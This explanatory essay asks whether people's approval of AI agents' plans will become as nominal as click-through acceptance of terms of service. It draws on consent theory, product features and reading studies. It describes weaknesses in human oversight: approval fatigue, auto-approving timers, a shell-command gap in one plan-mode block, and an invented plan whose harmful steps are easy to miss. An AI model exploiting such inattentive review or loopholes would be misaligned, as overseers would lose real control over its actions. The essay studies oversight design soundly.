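# Unread terms of service and the approval of AI plans

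## Accepting terms and approving plans: the two practices

Terms of service are the rules that a company sets for using its website, app or software. They are usually a standard-form contract, which the company writes and offers to everyone on the same terms. Customers can accept it or go elsewhere. Most accept it, and hardly any of them read it first. They agree by pressing a button or ticking a box, whether or not they have opened the text, which is why this is usually called click-through consent. Customers mostly accept privacy policies, which describe what companies do with personal data, without reading them either.

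Approving an AI agent's plan is a newer practice that looks similar on the screen to accepting terms of service. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Many agents can now show a written plan to the person who set the task and ask for approval before they start.

The argument linking the two practices is that people who accept terms without reading them will also approve plans without reading them. Their consent will then be nominal, meaning that they would have given it almost whatever the text said. This matters because some proposals for safe AI depend on asking people for approval.

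### How people accept terms

The practice is older than the web. Software used to come in a box with the licence inside, and the buyer accepted the licence by tearing the plastic film or by keeping the disks. Buyers usually paid first and read the licence afterwards, if at all. Lawyers call this shrinkwrap, and the names of the online forms are all plays on that term.

In *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for the western states, sorted those online forms by what the user has to do. A browsewrap puts the terms behind a link on the site, and the company treats anyone who keeps browsing as having agreed. A clickwrap puts the terms in front of the user with a box to tick or a button to press. A scrollwrap makes the user scroll through the whole text before the button works, which ensures only that the text appears on the screen. A sign-in wrap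 falls between a browsewrap and a clickwrap, with a notice near some other button that pressing it also means agreeing to the terms.

The case was about a sign-in wrap. In January 2020, Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to ClassPass, a company that sells access to gyms. Three successive screens each had a line of small grey type that mentioned the Terms of Use, with a blue link, near a button marked "Continue" or "Redeem now". The second paragraph of the terms required private arbitration and waived her right to join a class action. She could finish the purchase without opening the link. Two judges held that she had never clearly agreed to the terms. The third disagreed, finding that she had been notified three times and had assented each time.

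Courts generally enforce terms that users accept by clicking "I agree", even if the users didn't read them. They ask whether the user had reasonable notice and a chance to read the terms, as Bayley explained in *The Clicks That Bind* (2009), a guide for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

*1st appellate ruling on digital terms sets tone for disputes* (2024), by the law firm Covington, quotes the English Court of Appeal on the "fact of life that most people (dare I say it, even lawyers)" click without reading the small print.

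### What a plan looks like

Suppose the treasurer of a small choir asks an agent to move the membership list to a new mailing service and chase up unpaid fees. The agent might come back with this invented plan:

1. Open the membership spreadsheet and the fee records.
2. Remove duplicates and anyone who has not paid since 2024.
3. Open an account with the new mailing service, using the choir's card.
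4. Upload the cleaned list.
5. Draft a reminder based on last year's letter.
6. Send it to every member on the list with an unpaid fee.
7. Delete the old spreadsheet and close the old mailing account.

Reading it takes perhaps twenty seconds, and there is a trap in it. Step 2 drops the people who owe the most, so the reminder in step 6 never reaches them, and step 7 may then destroy the choir's only record of who they were. Each step looks reasonable alone. (Step 3 will also involve accepting the mailing service's terms of service, which presumably nobody will read either.)

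Unlike a plan, a permission prompt comes in the middle of the task and concerns one action, such as deleting a particular file, which the user can allow or refuse. It is more exact than the plan. When the treasurer approves a plan that covers "anyone who has not paid since 2024", the treasurer doesn't know whether that means three people or ninety. But a prompt about deleting a spreadsheet doesn't show that the spreadsheet has become the last copy of something. The treasurer could work that out only from the plan, where steps 2, 6 and 7 appear together.

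Some systems let users change the plan at the start and also require approval for certain later actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. A user who wants museum tickets can edit the plan at the start, for instance to make the agent prefer the museums' own websites to resellers, and must separately approve the payment when the agent reaches it.

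Prompts are also far more numerous than plans, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how repeatedly clicking "approve" leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The company has since moved away from routine prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it announced that a second AI model would check each action in place of the user, at first on most of its subscription plans.

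The wider field is moving in the same direction. In a report on managing AI agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that as agents take on longer chains of action, humans become unable to approve each one. They want humans to make decisions at chosen points, according to how risky and how reversible an action is, and they list reviewing plans before execution among the tools for this. So when an agent produces a plan, it may be the one thing the user still has to approve, and whether anyone reads it matters more than it did when users were asked to approve every step.

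### Plan approval in current products

Claude Code has a plan mode, which the user switches on. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the user's source code until the user approves. The approval screen usually lets the user approve the plan and let the automated checker handle the rest, approve it but review every edit by hand, or send the agent back to keep planning. With the first option, a single keystroke accepts the plan and gives up most of the later chances to object. A user can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which elsewhere cycles between modes, approves the plan on this screen. A user who only wants to leave plan mode has to press Escape first.

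Google's coding agent Jules spares the user even more effort. According to Google's undated guide *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, Jules presents a plain-language description, a list of steps and any assumptions. The user expands each step to read it in full, then clicks to approve the plan. If the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves it. Google presents this as a convenience, with "no need to babysit".

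Cognition's coding agent, Devin, had a similar default to Jules. According to Cognition's help page *Interactive Planning*, Devin waited thirty seconds for feedback and then went ahead with its plan. Users could change the setting, or click "Wait for my approval" when a task was complex. Cognition may have changed this since.

A plan that starts on a timer is like browsewrap, because the user has done nothing that could be called agreeing except carry on with something else. The stakes are probably lower than they sound for Jules, which works on a cloned copy of the code in a virtual machine, so a bad plan may do little more than waste time. They would be higher for an agent with the choir's bank card.

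xAI takes the opposite line with its own coding agent. In the version that xAI's *Plan Mode* describes, as of July 2026, plan mode stays on until the user approves the plan or quits, and the settings that approve other actions automatically do not skip the review. Even an empty plan brings up the approval screen. The block has a hole in it, though, which xAI points out: it stops the agent's editing tools, and a command typed into the shell can still write to a file.

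These are tools for programmers, but the practice has spread to office work and research. Notion, which makes software for shared documents, has its agent list the goal, the steps, the pages it will change and the risks. The agent edits nothing until the user selects "Approve plan". OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a proposed research plan that the user can review and modify before the search begins.

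### Why safety proposals lean on the plan

The fullest case for making AI systems disclose their plans is the open agency model, which Eric Drexler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford set out in 2023. Drexler criticizes an older picture of AI risk, in which one powerful agent has its own goals and makes and carries out its own plans. Such an agent's plans may be unreadable and in effect secret, and humans may get only one chance to set its goals.

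Drexler proposes to split the work into roles. Generative models take a goal as a prompt and produce many different plans, most of which are discarded. Other systems compare and criticise the plans and help to select one. Others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitoring guides revisions. A single very capable model could in principle fill any or all of these roles.

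The advantage is that a plan has to leave the system that produced it. Whatever carries out the plan must be able to read it, so a person may be able to read it too. Drexler notes that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, he concludes that interpretability is important for proposals and less so for the processes that develop them. On this view, people who understand a plan don't need to understand the system that produced it.

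Drexler leaves rather open who approves a plan. Drexler writes of combining human guidance with delegation, and of people who continue to direct the systems, but does not specify a step at which a person must sign off before anything runs. The natural reading is that people choose among the plans that survive criticism. Drexler's everyday example is travel planning, where AI systems suggest alternatives, advise on the choice and then make the reservations.

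If that human choice is real, a plan has to get past both the critics and someone who will live with the outcome. If it is nominal, the only safeguard is the critics' quality and their independence from the planner. Jules already has such a critic. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that checks every plan that doesn't require human review, and reports a 9.5% reduction in the rate of failed tasks. That is useful, but the choir's plan could run without error and still lose the records.

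### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument from terms of service to plans goes like this:

1. People accept long texts, such as terms of service, without reading them.
2. They do so because reading costs time, because the text holds more than they can take in, and because the requests keep coming.
3. Plan approval shares those features: a plan takes time to read, it can be dense with detail, and there will soon be another one.
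4. The same causes have the same effect, so plan approval will be nominal too.

Someone can accept the first premise without accepting the second. Perhaps people skip terms mainly because they cannot change them, or because they trust the courts to strike out anything outrageous. In that case, people might read plans more carefully, since they can usually send a plan back for changes and cannot rely on a court to restore the choir's spreadsheet.

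The third premise depends a good deal on who is using what. Seven lines about a mailing list take less effort to read than twenty-six pages of contract, and a treasurer who approves one plan a month faces less overload and repetition than a programmer who approves thirty a day. These differences of degree somewhat weaken the fourth premise too, because weaker causes might produce a reader who checks one plan in three. That reader has not given up reading, but a dangerous plan would still have a two-in-three chance of being approved unread.

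## What separates real consent from nominal consent

Whether someone who reads one plan in three really consents to the other two depends on what consent requires. Medicine has the most developed answer. Surgeons do things that would be assault without the patient's permission, so doctors, courts and philosophers have argued for decades over what consent requires beyond a signed form.

### The parts of informed consent

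*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) lists the elements that most writers on medical consent accept: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. Competence is the ability to make the decision, and we can safely assume that a treasurer choosing a mailing service has it. The other four elements require that the patient hears what the treatment involves, understands it, decides free of coercion and manipulation, and then authorises it.

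Authorising a plan means more than going along with it. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a patient, John, who accepts a treatment plan because the doctor has more or less ordered it, much as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal. John has assented to the plan but has not authorised it. To do that, he would have to use his own authority to give the doctor the right to act, and take on some responsibility for what follows. A user who clicks "Approve" on an AI's plan may not be doing either of these things.

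Real consent doesn't always require disclosure. A doctor who needs an operation can give well-informed consent to it without having it explained.

According to Faden and Beauchamp, "informed consent" has two meanings that people confuse. One is autonomous authorisation, in which someone intentionally permits a proposal that they substantially understand, without being controlled by anyone else. The other is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital, a regulator or a court.

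A person can authorise something autonomously without giving legally valid consent, and the reverse is also possible. In one example, Carol, who is nineteen, decides after long discussion to give a kidney to her injured twin, but her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one. Her authorisation is autonomous but has no legal effect. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not.

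Click-through consent works like the North Carolina form. American privacy law can require even less. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) describes how an organisation posts a notice and the law deems people to have consented if they keep doing business with it or fail to opt out. Frischmann and Rajtmajer object in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* that such mechanisms change people's legal relationships without requiring actual consent. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue that US law as a whole has come to rely more on consent while doubts have grown about whether real consent is feasible.

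Faden and Beauchamp would keep the rules for obtaining consent, since institutions can't directly observe what people are thinking. They would judge a set of rules partly by its "false positives", the approvals that satisfy the rules although the person has not autonomously authorised anything. By that measure, an approval screen works badly if it collects thousands of clicks from people who haven't read what they are approving, even if its records are in order. Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, but they accept that the concept could extend to everyday authorisations such as hiring a human agent.

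### How much a person has to understand

If valid consent required full understanding, many participants in medical research would not have given it. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, cite a survey of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials. In the survey, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already been proved the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. About 64% failed to identify that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard care, yet nobody halted the trials.

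Millum and Bromwich argue that people can give valid consent without understanding everything that has been disclosed to them. They compare two cases in which a researcher tells a volunteer that a drug has risks A and B and perhaps others as yet unknown. In one case that is all the researcher knows, and in the other the researcher also knows about risk C and keeps quiet. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, but the consent is valid only where the researcher hid nothing. So disclosure must have some purpose other than producing understanding. They conclude that it protects the volunteer from a kind of illegitimate control by the person asking. People then need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to.

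Dougherty argues in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that consent is valid only if the person was in a good enough position to decide, which can require understanding the risks and the alternatives. Whoever asks for consent has a duty to help them into that position. In Dougherty's example, a physician doesn't mention that removing the prostate will cause sterility, and a patient who doesn't want to become sterile signs. The physician cannot rely on that signature, because the patient signed only as a result of the physician's failure to tell him.

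These views lead to different conclusions about the choir treasurer. On Millum and Bromwich's view, a treasurer who knows that the plan moves the membership list has probably consented to that, even with only a vague idea of step 2. Dougherty would want the treasurer to know that the plan might destroy the only record of who owes money.

### O'Neill's objection to specific consent

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that making the plan more explicit can't fix this. In *Some limits of informed consent*, she argues that consent is a propositional attitude, like believing or hoping. People consent to an action under some description of it, but they don't automatically consent to everything the description implies or everything the action will cause.

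O'Neill's example comes from Alder Hey, a British hospital. Some parents had consented to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies, and objected when they learned that the hospital had removed organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill says the parents were right as a point of logic. Similarly, a treasurer who approves removing "anyone who has not paid since 2024" has not consented to removing the people who owe the most, even though they are the same people.

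More detail narrows the gap between nominal and real consent but can't close it, because a description can always be extended and will become too long for the reader to take in well before it is complete. O'Neill (2001) adds in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, a paper on genetic databases, that silence can't close the gap either. People who don't protest may not have noticed what was happening, or may be idle, cynical or afraid of the consequences of objecting.

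O'Neill gives consent a more modest purpose, to provide reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. People therefore need a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to change their minds. The expandable steps in Jules meet the first two requirements fairly well. The third is harder to meet when an action can't be undone. O'Neill concedes that nobody can put an appendix back, and the choir may also be unable to recover its deleted spreadsheet.

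Agents add further difficulties for consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of thirty experts, describes an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another. The first restaurant still has the address. If one agent has passed work to another, the second may continue after the user withdraws consent.

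The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* raises an objection to accounts like O'Neill's. If a doctor gives an excellent explanation but finds that the patient has misunderstood a crucial risk, the doctor ought to try again, even though nobody was deceived or coerced. That seems right, and it matters for AI plans because a user can misunderstand a plan that is entirely honest. O'Neill's standard is also lenient toward people who don't read what they approve. She holds that a patient who decides on limited information has judged that it was enough. In a sense, a user who could have expanded every step of a plan but expanded none has made the same judgment.

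### A counterfactual test

A stricter way to tell real from nominal consent is to imagine that the text had contained an item the person would refuse if someone pointed it out, while their hurry, habits and trust stayed the same. If they would have approved anyway, their consent was nominal as far as that item goes.

Most consent is partly real and partly nominal. A treasurer who skims an AI's plan might notice "send £5,000 to this account" and miss "delete the old spreadsheet". Consent is entirely nominal only when almost nothing in the text could have changed the person's answer.

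The test's items also need to be strong deal-breakers. In *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty describes an approach that grades deal-breakers by strength, where a weak one would put the person off in a few circumstances and a strong one in nearly all. If the item is weak, someone who accepts it may just not have minded it much that day.

Medical law uses a similar question. In the D.C. Circuit case *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had operated on Canterbury's back without telling him of a 1% risk of paralysis. The lecture slides *Informed Consent Causation* set out what such a patient has to show, including that they would have refused if told and that a reasonable patient would have refused too. But the courts imagine a patient who has learned of the risk, while the test for nominal consent changes what the document says and assumes the person reads it no more carefully than before.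 Canterbury might well have refused an operation after a frank talk with the surgeon and still have signed a form that listed the same risk on page nine.

People ordinarily use the word "consent" more loosely than this. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers found across more than two dozen scenarios that most laypeople think someone can consent even when they have been defrauded. Many people would presumably say that a person who accepts terms of service without reading them has consented too, and they may be using the word correctly. But if a safety scheme depends on human approval, the contents of the plan need to affect whether the person approves it.

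Four cases show where the test works and where it needs help.

A shopkeeper signs a lease that only her lawyer has read. Her consent is real because the lawyer would have told her about a ruinous clause and she would have refused to sign. Faden and Beauchamp similarly say that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make all the treatment decisions. The shopkeeper's consent is real only if the lawyer actually reads the lease, knows what she would object to and tells her. An automated checker that looks for programming errors doesn't meet those conditions for a choir.

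Someone who accepts a well-known firm's terms because the firm has never caused trouble gives only nominal consent, since they would have accepted the terms even if an outrageous clause had been added that morning. Accepting may still be sensible. If the clause had been there for a year, customers would have complained and newspapers might have reported it. But a firm's reputation takes time to reflect bad terms, and it reflects only those that upset many people. Reputation is much less useful for judging a plan that an AI agent wrote ten seconds ago for one user, because nobody else has seen that plan.

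**Reading without understanding.** A conscientious user might read every line of a plan full of shell commands and understand none of them. This consent is nominal too, because the user would still have approved the plan if one command had been swapped for another. *Contentment is not consent* discusses an extreme version from Dougherty, in which a patient and a medic share no language. Dougherty holds that valid consent is impossible there, however much goodwill both have. The patient's refusal would still count, because people don't need to understand a proposal to turn it down.

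Consent can be nominal because the person has no alternative. Suppose an employee reads and understands the terms of software the company requires, dislikes them, and accepts because the job depends on it. The employee would have accepted a worse clause too, so the test correctly classes this consent as nominal, but it doesn't show why. A shorter or clearer text would not help, because the employee already understood the terms and couldn't act on that understanding.

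Whether the person would have noticed the bad item and whether they could have refused it are therefore separate questions. Work on overseeing AI makes much the same distinction. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (being able to know what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. A choir treasurer can usually send a plan back without penalty. An employee with a quota of approvals may not be able to, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding a system should carry no career penalty.

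### Measuring whether an approval is real

Nobody can directly observe what a person would have done with a different text, so researchers and companies have to infer it. The easiest evidence to collect is an access log. If the terms sit behind a link and the user never opened it, the user almost certainly didn't read them there. Opening the link is very weak evidence that the user read them. Reading is even harder to infer when a plan appears on the same screen as the approval button, because the log will show that every user "opened" it. A record of which steps each user expanded would be more informative.

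Time on page is better evidence that someone didn't read a plan than that they did. If the treasurer approves the choir's plan after two seconds, they almost certainly haven't read it. If they approve it after two minutes, they may have studied it carefully or left it open while doing something else.

Comprehension questions, which produced the cancer-trial figures, get closer to what matters. They measure what someone understood of the points the examiner chose to ask about, but not whether that understanding affected the decision. People who know a quiz is coming will also read more carefully than usual. The shopkeeper would fail such a quiz even though her consent was real.

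It is also hard to agree on how much people must understand for their consent to count. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel of experts who agreed on the facts people must understand before giving samples to a biobank. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants hadn't understood all of them, even after a second attempt. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who didn't understand them.

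Planting a clause comes closest to the counterfactual test because it changes the text. Researchers have planted clauses in the terms of a fictitious social network called NameDrop, and Anthropic has planted dangerous commands among those that programmers are asked to approve. A person who approves a planted item has failed on that item, but this is weaker evidence about how they would handle subtler ones. Someone who noticed the clause may also have taken it for a joke or assumed that no court would enforce it. The employee with no alternative would notice the clause and accept it anyway. A person who refuses a planted item may refuse many other things too, so researchers also need to measure how often the same people refuse harmless requests.

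### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Companies usually already know what share of requests people approve, but an approval rate of 98% can look like rubber-stamping even when every decision is correct. For example, if an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 20 and approves the other 980.

A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 3% of requests at random approves 97%. This reviewer looks slightly stricter than the perfect one but catches, on average, only 0.6 of the 20 harmful requests. The two differ in their refusal rate for harmful requests minus their refusal rate for harmless ones, which is 100 percentage points for the perfect reviewer and zero for the random one.

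| Invented reviewer | Bad requests refused (of 20) | Good requests refused (of 980) | Approval rate | Difference in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 98% | 100 points |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 0.6 on average | 29.4 on average | 97% | 0 |
| Lenient | 10 | 98 | 89.2% | 40 points |
| Suspicious | 18 | 490 | 49.2% | 40 points |

Stopping one harmful request is also weak evidence that a reviewer reads the requests. The random reviewer, who never reads them, has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of missing all 20 harmful requests, and so about a 46% chance of stopping at least one.

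*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection rates, the reasons for rejection and the time reviewers spend, and warns that a high correction rate doesn't by itself show good oversight. For example, the suspicious reviewer in the table catches nearly everything but also refuses half of the good requests, and most users would switch the reviews off within a week.

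The lenient and suspicious reviewers get the same difference of 40 points, so that figure is not enough by itself. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, offers a way to separate them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems. If H is the refusal rate for bad requests, F is the refusal rate for good ones, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

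- sensitivity, the ability to tell bad from good, is z(H) − z(F);
- the criterion, the general leaning towards approval or refusal, is −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Both reviewers have a sensitivity of about 1.28, so they are equally good at spotting trouble. They differ only in how much of it they need to see before refusing. The lenient reviewer has a criterion of +0.64, and the suspicious one has a criterion of −0.64.

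Which leaning is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines this trade-off for overseers that are themselves language models. Giving them a detailed record of how an answer was produced cut the errors they missed from 1.4% to 0%, but raised false alarms on correct work from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of correct and flawed items, the record is worth having only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. In the invented example, where only 20 requests in 1,000 are bad, the same rates would raise that threshold above 700 times, because there are far fewer bad requests to miss than good ones to flag by mistake.

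All these calculations require knowing which requests were bad, and in ordinary use nobody knows. Planted bad requests avoid this problem, but a precise estimate takes many of them. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Planting several hundred would narrow the range, though by then the reviewer may be looking for plants instead of reading the plans.

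## How many people read terms before accepting them

Almost nobody opens the terms in real online shops. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, which sets out what a buyer may do with the software, and most of them read only a small part of it.

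These figures come from logs of what people did, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), describes the method. A research firm recruited a panel of American households that agreed to install a plug-in recording every page they visited and how long they stayed. The working paper uses records from January 2007 for a smaller sample of 45,091 households and 66 companies. All 66 companies posted their licences on their sites, but shoppers had to look for them.

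Many people visit a software company's website for reasons other than buying, such as finding a manual or watching an advert, so the researchers tried three definitions of a shopper. The loosest was anyone who looked at at least two pages, and the strictest was anyone who started to pay. The definition made little difference to how often shoppers looked at a licence. Of 120,545 visits of at least two pages to companies that sold software, 55 included a look at a licence, or about 0.05%. When the researchers combined each user's visits to a company over the month and counted only those that reached the checkout, the figure was 6 in 3,534, or 0.17%.

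Even these numbers overstate how many people read the terms, because one second on the page counted as a look. Half of the 55 looks lasted 29 seconds or less, and the average licence was about 2,300 words long.

Shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licence if the software was free, which might make them suspect a catch, or if the company had smaller revenues. People seem to check more when they have more reason to worry, but the rate for free software was still under 1%. The logs are nearly twenty years old, and they can't show whether someone already knew the terms from an earlier purchase.

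### Can a few readers protect everyone?

Bakos and colleagues wanted to test the informed-minority hypothesis, which Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde applied to contracts in 1979. It explains how terms could be fair even if most people never read them. A seller who can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone the same contract. If enough buyers read it and refuse to buy because of bad terms, the seller loses more in sales than it saves by keeping those terms, so it improves the contract for everyone, including the buyers who don't read it.

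Lawyers and economists have often used this argument against regulating standard-form contracts, and American judges have used a similar one. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a shrinkwrap licence, and Judge Easterbrook wrote that competition among vendors protects consumers.

The hypothesis holds only if the minority who read the terms is large enough. Suppose a seller has 1,000 potential buyers for a $50 program that costs nothing to copy. A better contract, with a year of technical support, would cost the seller $10 a copy. If the seller offers it, everyone buys and the seller makes 1,000 × $40 = $40,000. If the seller offers the worse contract and two people read it and leave, the seller makes 998 × $50 = $49,900. The better contract earns more only if more than 200 buyers would read the worse one and leave.

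In general, if readers always reject bad terms and otherwise buy as often as anyone else, the share of readers has to be at least

(c₁ − c₀) / (p − c₀)

where p is the price and c₁ and c₀ are the seller's costs per copy under the good and bad terms.

The $10 in the example is based on an estimate in the working paper, where Bakos and colleagues looked at what software companies charged for support and put its cost at around 20% of the product's price. That makes the required share of readers about 20%, roughly 200 times the share of shoppers they saw opening a licence. Sellers would do better to lose every reader than to offer this better term. Two readers in 1,000 could win only an improvement that cost the seller ten cents or less on a $50 program.

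The 20% figure is rough, since companies may charge much more for support than it costs them. Even if support cost them only a tenth of what they charge, the seller would need 20 readers in every 1,000.

This doesn't prove that the terms were bad. Sellers may also worry about their reputation, which even one reader of the contract can damage. In February 2009 a consumer blog noticed that Facebook had changed its terms to users' disadvantage, news outlets picked up the story, and Facebook changed them again. An obscure software company is less likely to face such publicity. Shoppers didn't seem to learn about licences from review sites either. In 148,552 visits, the researchers found only three shoppers who had looked up anything about licences on such sites, and one of them had found a spoof.

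Marotta-Wurgler later described a separate comparison of more than 500 software contracts in an interview, NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*. Contracts that buyers could see only after paying were no worse than those they could see beforehand. If sellers offered better terms because shoppers read them, the contracts hidden until payment should have been worse.

The informed minority would be even less help with AI plans, because an agent usually writes each plan for a single user.

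### Making the terms harder to miss

The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, recommended that software sellers make buyers click "I agree" beside the text of the licence, hoping that shoppers would read it if they couldn't overlook it. Marotta-Wurgler tested this idea in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, using browsing records from 47,399 households and 81 software retailers, only some of which required a click.

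Requiring shoppers to click to agree to a licence raised the share who opened it by 0.36 percentage points on average, or about one more shopper in 278. After adjusting for differences between the companies, products and shoppers, Marotta-Wurgler found no reliable increase. In 381 visits, shoppers reached a checkout where they had to agree to a licence behind a link, and they opened it in two of them. Because these numbers are small, Marotta-Wurgler calculates that the true rate could be as high as 3% when each user's visits over a month are counted together, which is still far short of 20%.

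Three retailers displayed the licence itself in a scrolling box next to the button. Half of the visitors spent 65 seconds or less on those pages, but they were also typing in billing details, so they probably spent most of that time on the form.

Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, also found that people who opened the licence were equally likely to buy the product however strongly the terms favoured the seller. They may have skimmed too quickly to notice the bad terms, or noticed them and cared more about the price. Either way, the terms don't seem to have affected their decision, so even the consent of these rare readers looks largely nominal.

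### The kidney and the first-born child

The logs show whether people opened a text, but not which terms they would have tolerated. To find out, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a social network they had made up for their study, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*.

The students could read the privacy policy or skip it with a "quick join" option, and 74% skipped it. All the students then saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and half spent 14 seconds or less. One clause allowed NameDrop to pass users' data to the US National Security Agency and to employers. Another required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. In a blog post about the experiment, Sovern quotes a provision that kept the agreement enforceable until 2050 for users without children. About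 93% of the students accepted the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses.

Results from students are easy to dismiss because students are young and may have little to lose. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, recruited through a commercial survey panel. The new terms required users to give NameDrop a kidney within six months and to pay for the surgery. Users who couldn't spare a kidney could instead give a hand, a foot or an eyeball, among other things.

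| | Students | Adults aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 543 | 500 |
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
| Average time on the terms | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Median time on the terms | 14 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Accepted the privacy policy | 97% | 91.4% |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |
| Planted payment | First-born child | Kidney or other body part |

Eighty-three of the older adults refused the terms, but when the researchers asked everyone to describe any concerns about the policies, only four people mentioned the organs. The older adults who refused hadn't spent significantly longer on the terms than those who accepted, whereas the students who refused had spent about 90 seconds longer than the other students. Many of the older adults' refusals may therefore have had little to do with what the terms contained, like those of a reviewer who turns down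 requests at random.

An open question about concerns is a rough way to find out who noticed a clause. Some people may have noticed the kidney clause without mentioning it, so the four who mentioned it are a minimum. But even if all 83 people who refused had noticed it, 417 others accepted.

These situations were also artificial. The older adults knew they were taking part in a university study and may have trusted the university not to trick them. The researchers had also told them that they could delete their accounts afterwards. The survey continued whichever button they chose, so they lost nothing by refusing. And a professional network may not have interested people near retirement.

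The comparison with the shopping logs suggests that people are more likely to open the text in an experiment like this than in real life. About a quarter of the NameDrop participants opened the privacy policy, over a hundred times the rate at which shoppers opened licences. The older adults chose between two equally prominent buttons, one of which offered to show them the policy, which is not how shops usually present it. In an earlier experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, the policy of a fake search engine was behind a link, and none of the 120 participants clicked on it.

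The software company PC Pitstop also tested whether users read its licence agreement by including an offer of a reward for anyone who got in touch. According to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, four months passed before a user noticed the offer and claimed the $1,000 prize.

### A short text, already on the screen

Steinfeld's eye-tracking experiment, published in 2016, had more hopeful results. One group saw a privacy policy on the screen with a box to tick, and another saw only the box and a link to the policy. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that almost 80% of the people with the link ticked the box without opening the policy. Those shown the policy spent close to a minute on it.

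Steinfeld's policy was only 451 words long, so a minute at an ordinary reading speed is enough for a little over half of it. The average student spent a similar time, 51 seconds, on NameDrop's terms, which is enough for about a twentieth of them.

Displaying the text by default can't be the whole explanation, because NameDrop also displayed its terms to everyone, and they were roughly ten times as long as Steinfeld's policy. It seems likely that displaying the text gets people to start reading and that its length largely determines how soon they stop. Sitting at an eye-tracker may also have made Steinfeld's participants more attentive than they would have been at home.

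This is more encouraging for AI plans than anything in the shopping logs, because an agent usually displays its plan next to the approval button. The choir's plan is also less than a fifth as long as the policy in Steinfeld's study. But Steinfeld's participants still didn't spend long enough on the policy to read all of it carefully, and someone who reads a plan the same way could miss a dangerous step at the end.

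*Designing for understanding*, a more recent eye-tracking study, compared three layouts of a privacy policy: continuous text, collapsible sections, and collapsible sections with short previews. The layout changed where people looked, and they were more satisfied with the more interactive versions, but their understanding didn't consistently improve. Google's Jules presents its plans as similarly expandable steps, so users might like that format without learning much more from it.

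### What people say about their own reading

The share of people who say they read terms and privacy policies ranges from 1% to 65% across surveys, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019). In one survey of 92 students taking a contracts course at Cornell Law School, 4% of those who shopped online said they generally read the contracts.

The survey questions vary, which explains part of the range, but people also overstate how much they read. In the second NameDrop study, 77.6% of participants had just skipped the privacy policy, but only 48.4% gave answers amounting to "often" or "sometimes" when asked whether they often joined services without reading the terms. In a companion survey, the participants estimated that they had spent over 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they signed up, while those who opened NameDrop's spent an average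 of 70 seconds on it.

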